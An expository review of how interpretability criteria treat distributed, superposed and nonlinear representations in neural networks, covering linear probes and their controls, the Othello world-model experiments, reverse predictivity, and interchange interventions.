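# Distributed and Linearly Readable Representations in Neural Networks: How Criteria of Interpretability Treat Each

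## Local, distributed and nonlinear codes, and what a criterion of interpretability is

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each made of many simple units called neurons. A neuron typically takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The people who build a network design its training, but the training sets the weights, so they often cannot explain why the network behaves as it does.

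Mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, tries to explain neural networks by studying the representations and computations inside them. A typical finding is that one layer holds the sentiment of the text and later layers use it. Researchers need a test before they accept such a claim. Most tests in use look for a compact variable that a linear map (in the simplest case, a weighted sum of neurons) can read out or replace. But information can also be spread over thousands of neurons, or encoded so that no weighted sum recovers it, and different tests then give different results on the same network.

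The numbers that a layer produces for one input make up its activation, or hidden state. Researchers treat the activation as a vector with one coordinate per neuron, so a layer of d neurons has a d-dimensional activation space. In a plain feedforward network, this vector determines everything the network computes afterwards, as Bau (2024) points out in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. It must therefore contain, in some form, any information about the input that later layers use. A feature here is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, such as whether a text is a question.

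### One neuron for each thing, or a pattern over many

The simplest arrangement gives every entity its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation. They defined a distributed representation as one in which a pattern of activity over many neurons represents each entity, and each neuron helps to represent many entities. A variable copied onto a hundred neurons that do nothing else is not distributed in this sense, because each of those neurons represents only that variable.

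Hinton and colleagues valued distributed representations partly because they generalize automatically. Suppose a network represents chimpanzees and gorillas with similar patterns of activity, and it learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the connections from the active neurons. Many of the same neurons are active for gorillas, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If each animal were represented by a single neuron of its own, the network would need some extra process to generalize from chimpanzees to gorillas.

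The word "distributed" has never had a single clear meaning. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, complained that the two terms describe neural codes poorly and invite misreading. *Distributed vs. local representation* mentions another sense, in which one set of connection weights holds many associations, that concerns connections rather than activity. The most useful distinction for interpretability comes from Olah (2023), whose *Distributed Representations* borrows examples that Thorpe devised in 1989 to illustrate codes in the brain.

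Neurons that are either on or off can represent the sixteen combinations of four colours and four shapes in several ways. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each combination. Another code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square switches on two of them. A third code uses only four neurons, which have sixteen possible on-off patterns, and assigns one pattern to each combination. These patterns need not be related to colour or shape.

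Thorpe's names for these codes place them on one scale from local to distributed. Olah argues that the eight-neuron code uses composition, while the four-neuron code uses a different strategy, superposition. In composition, independent features each have their own representation, and these add up to represent an object. Superposition represents more items than there are neurons.

The difference affects how the code can be read. In the eight-neuron code, the green neuron means green whatever the shape, while in the four-neuron code a weighted sum cannot pick out most colours or shapes. In the local code, adding up the four "green" neurons gives a perfect readout of green, but the network has no unit for green as such, and Olah thinks it would be wrong to credit it with a colour feature. A successful linear readout therefore shows that the information is present, but it is little evidence of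 which units the network keeps it in.

Composition and superposition trade off because both use the same limited set of activation patterns. A set of m on-off neurons has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the code needs 2^n patterns to distinguish the combinations, so n cannot exceed m. If only one item occurs at a time, the same neurons can store 2^m items, though recovering them takes a nonlinear step. Networks can mix the two strategies when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, because most combinations then never occur and their patterns are free for other uses.

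In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained each network to compress a list of n features, x, into a smaller list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When most features were active most of the time, the network kept the m most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were sparse, it stored more than m of them along overlapping directions, such as five features in two dimensions. This overlap causes interference, since one active feature also produces weak signals for others, and the ReLU filters out part of it. The same network without the ReLU never used superposition.

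Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many neurons such packing requires. They separate two claims that people often conflate. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of neurons recovers each feature to within a small error. With m features, at most k of them active at once, on the order of k·log(m/k) neurons suffice if any decoder is allowed. A linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) neurons, and on the order of k²·log m are enough. For a fixed k, both requirements grow only logarithmically with m, so a layer can hold a very large number of features with either decoder. But the number of neurons needed grows roughly with k² for a linear decoder and with k for a nonlinear one. A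 network can therefore represent features linearly and still pack them too tightly for a linear decoder to recover them.

Here, "superposition" always means having more features than dimensions. Smolensky (1990) used the word to mean that the pattern for "A and B" equals the pattern for A plus the pattern for B. This is additivity, which is closer to what Olah calls composition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) quotes Smolensky's definition and illustrates it with a vision network, whose activation for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its activations for separate pictures of each.

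### Two variables in two neurons

A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. Let a and b be variables, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let a layer have two neurons, h₁ and h₂.

In code A the neurons hold (a, b). Each variable has its own neuron.

In code B the neurons hold ((a+b)/√2, (a−b)/√2). Each variable affects both neurons and each neuron depends on both variables, so code B meets both halves of the 1986 definition. The variables are still easy to recover, since a = (h₁+h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁−h₂)/√2. Code B is code A rotated by 45 degrees with one axis flipped. Each variable lies along a single direction in activation space that is not aligned with either neuron's axis.

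| a | b | Code A | Code B | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (0, √2) | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1) | (0, −√2) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−√2, 0) | +1 |

Olah calls a rotated code distributed only in a trivial sense, because rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. If the next step in the network is purely linear, the rotation is also harmless, because one can undo it in the following weights and get exactly the same outputs. Individual neurons then have no special status. An activation function such as the ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with such a function has a privileged basis, and asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only in a layer that has one.

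The neurons of code B would look polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. (Researchers dispute how often neurons in large networks really mix unrelated concepts.) Superposition can explain some polysemantic neurons, but not these, because two variables fit into two dimensions. The 2024 post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this point with almost the same numbers. A natural way for a network to multiply x by y is to form x+y and x−y, square them approximately, and take a quarter of the difference. In code B, likewise, ab = (h₁² − h₂²)/2, so the apparent scrambling of a and b may be the step before computing their product.

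In code A, the two neurons together determine the product ab, but no single neuron or direction represents it. If a weighted sum s = w₁a + w₂b + c had the same sign as ab in all four cases, ab·s would be positive in each case, and so would its total. But a² and b² are both 1, so ab·s equals w₁b + w₂a + c·ab, and a, b and ab each sum to zero over the four cases. The total is therefore zero, which is a contradiction. A linear threshold can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by answering +1 only when a and b are both +1. The best linear regression predicts zero in every case, because ab is uncorrelated with both a and b.

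Two ReLU neurons are enough to solve the problem, because ReLU(a+b) + ReLU(−a−b) − 1 equals ab in all four cases. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, observed that networks without an intermediate layer map similar inputs to similar outputs. The product does the opposite, since changing one variable always flips the answer and changing both restores it.

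Researchers have found something very similar in a trained network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes, small models trained to predict a variable from activations, distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent. A stone's colour is the product of two ±1 variables, one for whether the stone belongs to the player about to move and one for that player's colour. A layer can represent both variables along straight directions while a linear probe still can't recover the stone's colour.

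An encoding is a nonlinear code for a variable if a nonlinear function can recover the variable from it but no linear map can. The problem with admitting such codes is how many false claims would also be admitted. There are sixteen ways to label the four cases with +1 or −1, most of them of no interest. The table gives the maximum number of cases each kind of readout can get right and, in the last column, how many of the sixteen labellings it can reproduce perfectly from code A.

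| Readout | a in code A | a in code B | ab in code A | Labellings it can fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one neuron | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 16 |
| Threshold on a weighted sum of both | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 14 of 16 |
| Small nonlinear network | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 |

Only the nonlinear readout fits ab, but it also fits every other labelling. The linear readout fits every labelling except ab and its negative. With so few cases, success with either readout means little.

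### When many parts share the work

Codes A and B and the product all concern how a layer stores a variable, which is separate from how the network computes it. Suppose a hundred neurons each add a hundredth of a's value along the same direction in the next layer. A linear readout of that direction then recovers a exactly. If a is 1, removing any one neuron lowers the stored value to 0.99, which barely changes the readout. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time might conclude that none of them matters. In spread computation like this, many neurons, attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) or layers each contribute a little.

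The two questions are independent, so a test for one property is not evidence about the other. A variable can be linearly readable at every layer while many parts help compute it, and two neurons were enough to compute the product ab, which no linear map could read from their inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes it.

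Hinton and colleagues raised this concern in 1986. They wrote that people who build a network by hand, with one unit per concept, tend to think they understand its behaviour, but that this understanding can be an illusion if the "entire, distributed pattern of interacting influences" produces the behaviour. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, goes further with an argument borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess-playing system may obey the rule for moving knights without storing the rule anywhere, because a collection of circuits and heuristics can have the right dispositions. In that case no search, however good, will find a variable that represents the rule, because none exists.

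### The linear representation hypothesis

Most current tests depend, openly or not, on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Smith distinguishes a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are represented this way, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Code B fits both forms if the network uses only the features a and b. If the network also uses ab but encodes it only implicitly, the weak form still holds for that layer, but the strict version of the strong form, which requires every feature to be a direction, is false.

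Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. A single counterexample would refute the strong form as Lee and colleagues restate it, without the words "or the vast majority", and they list several candidates, such as circular codes for the days of the week. The weak form cannot be refuted this way, because its defenders can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose replacing the general question with claims that each name the model, the location in the model, the feature and the data. The feature is then linearly represented there if some linear map (plus a constant) predicts it over those data with an average error below a stated tolerance. Whether the network uses that representation is a separate claim, which only an intervention can test.

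"Linear" is ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah admits that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had merged the idea that each feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features add together when several are present and scale with intensity. Olah regards the second as the more fundamental property, and it allows features that occupy a plane or a curved surface.

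Nor do researchers agree on what a feature is:

- For Garg and colleagues it is a function from input texts to numbers, which exists whether or not any model represents it.
- For Joshi and colleagues it is a subspace of the representation space, and whether it means anything to people is a question for further evidence.
- For Lee and colleagues it is any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in a network's representations or change by editing them.
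- Klindt and colleagues start from hidden variables that generated the data, such as the presence of an elephant in a picture.
- Elhage and colleagues weighed several definitions and wrote with one in mind: a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.
- Smith would also count variables internal to a computation, such as a loop counter, that match nothing in the input or the output.

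*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) traces part of the confusion to a distinction philosophers draw between a representation's vehicle, the thing inside the system, and its content, what the vehicle stands for. The subspace of Joshi and colleagues is a vehicle, while the function of Garg and colleagues is a content. What counts as a feature affects the results, because someone who takes a+b and a−b as the features will call code B local and code A distributed.

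### What a criterion has to do

A criterion of interpretability is a rule for deciding, from evidence about a network, whether a proposed account of its mechanism is right. It has to accept correct accounts, which a rule applied to one neuron at a time fails to do on code B, even though a rotation would recover everything. It also has to reject false accounts. The unrestricted nonlinear readout fails this requirement because it would have accepted any labelling. Loosening a test to admit more encodings usually makes it easier for false accounts to pass, so a looser test needs stricter controls. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic scores for verbal explanations of features can be high even on random structure.

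Even a good test may not rule out every rival account. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Other decompositions are possible, so the features they find remain underdetermined as mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity a test estimates and which rival accounts the evidence cannot distinguish.

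A criterion must also state what it assumes about encoding, because that assumption determines what a failure means. If a linear readout cannot find ab in code A, this shows only that no direction in that layer holds ab. The layer still contains the information, and the network can use it, since two ReLU neurons in the next layer would be enough to extract it.

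## Readout tests: what a linear probe shows and what it misses

Researchers most often test for a representation by training a linear probe. They run the network on many inputs, record one layer's activations, and fit a weighted sum of those activations, plus a constant, to predict a chosen variable. If the variable is a category, they count how often the probe is right on new inputs. If it is a quantity, they usually report R², the share of the variable's variance that the probe predicts. An R² of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. Many papers treat a high score as evidence that the layer represents the variable.

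### Why a weighted sum counts as explicit

The reasoning comes partly from neuroscience, where information in a brain region is sometimes called "explicit" if downstream neurons can read it out directly. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, credit DiCarlo and Cox (2007) with the link to linear decoding. To a first approximation, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and responds if the total is high enough. So if a weighted sum of one region's activity separates cats from dogs, a single neuron that receives enough of that activity could separate them too. The usual contrast is the retina, whose signals contain the information needed to tell cats from dogs, but the patterns for the two categories are so tangled that no weighted sum separates them.

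The argument applies even more directly to artificial networks, whose neurons compute weighted sums, but it is still only an approximation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, note that linear decoding can be too strict a standard for brains, because single biological neurons can compute some nonlinear functions. It can also be too lax, because each neuron connects to only some of the others, while a probe can draw on all of them. In an artificial network, a variable that can't be linearly decoded at one layer may be linearly decodable at the next, as the product ab was in the two-neuron example.

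Two more cautions from Kriegeskorte and Douglas also apply to neural networks. First, a decoder that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog shows only that the two pictures produce different activity, which is true even in the retina. To show that a region separates the categories, researchers have to test the decoder on pictures of cats and dogs that were not in its training data. Second, if one measurement contains a signal plus noise and another contains only the same noise, the best linear decoder gives the second measurement a large negative weight to cancel the noise. The direction that a probe reads is therefore not always the direction along which the network stores the variable.

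### How much information a given decoder can use

Mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, cannot capture the difference between the retina and later regions. It measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another for an observer with unlimited computing power, and processing cannot increase it. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does.

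Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited observer with a limited one. They choose a family V of allowed predictors. Each predictor f takes the activation X and returns a probability for every possible value of the variable Y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve:

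H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best predictor that ignores X:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The measured information depends on V, the family of predictors allowed. In code A, where one neuron holds a and the other holds b, the layer has 1 bit of information about ab if V contains all functions, but 0 bits if V contains only logistic regression predictors, which turn a weighted sum into a probability. In code B, the rotated version, logistic regression gets the full bit about a, but predictors limited to one neuron get only half a bit.

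V-information includes familiar measures as special cases. It equals mutual information when all functions are allowed. When predictors are linear and have Gaussian noise of fixed size, it equals R² multiplied by the variance of Y, so an ordinary probe score measures the information usable by an observer limited to those predictors. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through computation. Decrypting a message makes its topic easier to predict, and a network's layers can do the same for an image's category.

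No choice of decoder family is neutral. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the variable. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) uses small neural networks as decoders, because the later layers of the network under study also combine weighted sums with nonlinear steps. By that standard, ab is usable in code A. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear code can have high total information but low usable information.

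### A negative result that depended on the variable

The Othello model is the best-known case of a linear probe missing information that a model represents. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million sequences of random legal Othello moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules, yet only 0.01 percent of the model's top predictions were illegal moves. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

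The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20 percent, not far below the 27 to 29 percent they reached on an untrained network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7 percent. Their error rate on the untrained network was still about 26 percent, so the probe's extra power could not by itself explain the improvement. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. When they edited the activations to match a changed board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

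*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) uses the same trained model with different labels. Its probes classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move.

| Probe on the trained model | Accuracy before the first layer | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
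| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for "mine" and "yours", rising from 90.8 percent in the first layer to 99.5 percent. It also explains that these labels are the natural choice because the rules for a legal move depend only on which pieces belong to the player and which to the opponent.

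Both teams were right about the variable they tested, since this model encoded colour nonlinearly and ownership linearly. The nonlinear probe could compute colour by combining ownership with whose turn it was, a step the model itself may never have needed. Nanda and colleagues say their results add to those of Li and colleagues rather than contradict them. But the failure of a linear probe for colour did not support the wider conclusion that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear.

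### How a random layer can pass

Linear probes also make the opposite error. Take code A and add a third neuron with arbitrary weights, r = ReLU(a + b/2). In the four cases it takes the values 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and a weighted sum now recovers the product exactly:

ab = 4r − 2a − b − 2

The third neuron lets a linear probe read the product, even though nobody trained that neuron to compute it. Any neuron of the form ReLU(ua + vb) would do the same, as long as neither u nor v is zero. With three neurons, a linear probe can fit all sixteen ways of labelling the four cases, so its success on ab is no longer evidence that the network learned to compute the product.

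If a network computes enough random nonlinear functions of its input, a linear probe can recover almost any reasonably smooth variable to any desired accuracy. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) derive this result in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* from the theory of random features, which Rahimi and Recht developed in 2007. The number of random features needed grows in proportion to the number of variables. A high probe score may therefore show only that the layer is wide.

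### Reverse predictivity and the linear world model

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of network that would both pass a linear probe. In one, the variables account for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, they make up a small part of a large set of mostly unrelated nonlinear features.

They call the first kind a linear world model. Let z be the variables that generated the data, such as the positions of objects in a picture, and let z̃ be the same variables rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. A network's activation f(x) is a linear world model of z if

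f(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

where W is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant and ε is a remainder that is uncorrelated with z̃. The variance of the remainder must be at most σ² times the variance that the variables contribute. If σ² is zero, the activation is simply a linear image of the variables. The definition is much stricter than linear decodability, which says nothing about the size of the remainder.

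**Reverse predictivity.** An ordinary probe predicts the variables from the activation. Kutluozen and colleagues also predict the activation from the variables, and measure the share of its variance that they explain:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W_rev z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Here W_rev and μ are the best-fitting weights and constant. In the three-neuron example, the ordinary or "forward" R² for ab is 1, but the reverse R² is less than 0.03, because the product contributes little to the layer's total variance. A few variables cannot explain all the variance in a layer that varies in many directions, so the researchers also compute a ceiling, which for r independent variables is the share of variance in the r directions along which the activations vary most.

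**Spectral concentration** takes the same r directions, rescales them to equal variance, and measures how much of each is a linear function of the variables. In a linear world model, nearly all of each direction is a linear function of them.

In the transfer test, the researchers train a probe under one set of conditions and test it under another. A direction that represents position should still predict position when the drawing style changes.

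The first test of the diagnostics was a simulation with a known answer. It passed two numbers, drawn at random from a square, through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a two-layer ReLU network. Some networks kept their random starting weights, while others were trained to output the two numbers. The forward R² of the random networks approached 1 at a width of about 100 neurons, so an ordinary probe could not distinguish wider random networks from trained ones. The reverse R² of the random networks levelled off near 0.2.

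Training alone did not guarantee a linear world model. In networks with a width of 1,024 neurons, the reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 without it, although the forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that reading a variable from a low-variance direction takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the network to give the variable more variance.

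The other two diagnostics were less decisive. Spectral concentration in the random networks rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024, and at large widths their probes transferred almost as well as those of trained networks.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six pretrained vision transformers, a common type of image model. They generated pictures of four people and two animals in two drawing styles, one underwater and one set in the American West, and probed for the figures' twelve coordinates. The table compares each pretrained model with an untrained copy with random weights. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions for a probe trained on one style and tested on the other.

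| Model (pretrained / untrained) | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
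| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Pretraining raised reverse R² to seven to eleven times its value for random features, but none of the six pretrained models came close to being a linear world model. Within the DINOv3 family, positions could be decoded more accurately from the larger models, even though they accounted for a smaller share of the variance. That makes sense for a general-purpose image model, which has much more to represent than the positions of six figures. Results were similar for photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, where two pretrained models reached 28 to 36 percent of the ceiling, compared with 7 to 11 percent for untrained ones.

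The diagnostic can mislead on simpler images. On dSprites, a set of pictures of single shapes on a plain background, the untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the pretrained one only 0.09. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in these images, so an untrained network whose representations stay close to the input scores well. The result also depends on how researchers encode the variables as numbers. In two of six combinations of model and simple dataset, changing the encoding reversed which of the pretrained and untrained models scored higher.

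High scores do not prove that a network is a linear world model, though low scores rule it out for the chosen variables. Kutluozen and colleagues add that their diagnostics are linear, so a variable that a network encodes faithfully along a curved surface also scores low. Variables also score low when their directions are rarely active, have little variance, or overlap with others in superposition. Reverse predictivity is a good way to avoid mistaking random features for learned structure, but like a linear probe, it misses nonlinear codes. It is also stricter than the weak linear representation hypothesis requires, because a network can use a direction that carries very little of its variance.

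### Controls on the probe

Reverse predictivity examines the activations. Older remedies examine how much of the work the probe itself is doing.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in its context. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorizing each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

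| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a percentage point over the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the meaningless one, can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe with either task.

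One weakness of the control is that its score depends partly on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts a language model, and this probe reached 74.48 percent on the random tags. Other tests had suggested that the probe learned little by itself, so the paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. Selectivity also counts against nonlinear codes, because the nonlinear capacity a probe needs to read ab from code A also helps it memorize random labels. Barez and colleagues rightly treat low selectivity as inconclusive, since it does not show that the variable is absent.

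A probe might exploit cues other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them in. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another (chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1). Such a control rules out only the shortcut it was designed for, so the probes could still be using others.

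Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort as well as accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress the labels, but then Bob needs the probe too. The cost is

description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

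One method directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Another sends the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each one, so a pattern that takes many examples to learn takes more bits to encode. Both measure how hard it is to extract one variable from one layer, not how long a description of the whole network would be.

Description length distinguished real tags from random ones better than accuracy did. On ELMo's input layer, a large nonlinear probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent), yet the real tags took only 163 kilobits to send and the random ones took 267. On the next layer, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. Description length also penalizes nonlinear codes less than a strict linear test does. A probe needs only two hidden neurons to compute ab, so given many examples, the description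 length for ab should be slightly longer than for a and far shorter than for random labels, which a probe has to memorize. But researchers still have to choose a family of probes and how to penalize the complex ones. Hewitt and colleagues consider this penalty analogous to the choice of V.

Conditional probing, their own proposal, handles information that was already available elsewhere. Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run". A probe on that layer would do worse than one on the plain word, although the layer adds something that the word lacks. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the baseline B together with the layer's activation φ, and another on the baseline alone, with zeros in place of the activation:

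score = performance([B; φ]) − performance([B; 0])

On ELMo, ordinary baseline subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits about part of speech and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline between the layers was a loss of information that the input already supplied. In RoBERTa, a later and deeper language model, the part-of-speech information missing from the input stayed available in much deeper layers than earlier tests had suggested. The score still depends on the choice of baseline, and with nonlinear probes it can also credit a layer with information that the layer does not have by itself. If the baseline is a and the layer holds b, conditional probing gives the layer a full bit about ab, although b alone carries no information about the product.

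Testing a probe under new conditions is the most direct check on shortcuts, but the results must be scored carefully. When Kutluozen and colleagues moved a probe from one drawing style to the other without recalibrating it, its R² for the pretrained model fell to −58.8 because the scale of the activations had changed. After they rescaled the output, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.02 or less for untrained networks, so the probe's directions had partly carried over even though its raw predictions had not. However, successful transfer does not prove that a network learned the variable, since the untrained CLIP model transferred almost as well as the pretrained one, and an untrained ResNet-50, an older type of image network, did better than its pretrained version.

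### Decodable information and used information

A probe that passes every control shows that the layer contains the information in a form that a simple decoder could use. Baker and colleagues distinguish this from the claim that the network uses the information. For example, a linear decoder may be able to read the texture of a maze's walls from a rat's brain activity, even though the rat finds its way by other cues.

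Kleinman and colleagues observed something similar during training. They trained a network on images from ten numbered classes, but only to classify each image's class number as odd or even. Early in training, the last layer gained usable information about which of the ten classes an image belonged to. After roughly 100 passes through the data, the layer lost that information, while the network's accuracy on the odd-even task kept improving. A probe early in training would therefore have found class information that the finished network did not need.

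In philosophy, *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. An accurate city map fails as a representation of the city if someone uses it only to soak up spilled milk. Probe accuracy is mainly evidence about the first condition. If the probe is linear, its success is also a reason to think that the system can exploit the information, but it does not test whether the state plays a causal role in behaviour.

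To test whether a model uses a variable that a probe can read, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes to match. Nanda and colleagues did this for Othello by adding their probe directions to the activations, so that the model would treat one of "your" pieces as "mine". They compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it, so the model was using those directions.

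From about the middle of the game, the model often arrived at the correct legal moves in a layer before the first one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. This suggests that it did not always need the full board to choose a move. Yet editing the board directions in late-game positions changed its moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model runs several circuits at once and that the board is only one of the things it relies on.

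## Interchange interventions: replacing a variable along a direction

Nanda and colleagues edited the Othello model's activations by adding probe directions to them. In a more general method, called an interchange intervention or activation patching, researchers run the network on one input, overwrite part of its activation with the matching part from a second input, and compare the output with what a proposed algorithm predicts. The theory behind this comparison is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

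### Matching an algorithm to a network

The method starts with a proposed algorithm, drawn as a graph whose nodes are variables, with arrows to each variable from those it depends on. For example, an algorithm might compute a and b from the input, then return +1 if both are +1 and −1 otherwise. To intervene on a, a researcher sets its value by hand and lets the later nodes compute as usual. If the input gives a = −1 and b = +1, the algorithm returns −1, but setting a to +1 changes the result to +1.

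A neural network is also a causal graph, with a node for every neuron. A researcher intervenes on it by fixing some neurons at chosen values and then running the later layers.

Comparing the two graphs takes a translation, τ, from states of the network to values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the following holds for every input x and every matching pair of interventions:

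τ(network's state on x, after the intervention) = algorithm's state on τ(x), after the translated intervention

Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. This requirement is much stronger than matching outputs on ordinary inputs, because many algorithms compute the same function through different intermediate steps.

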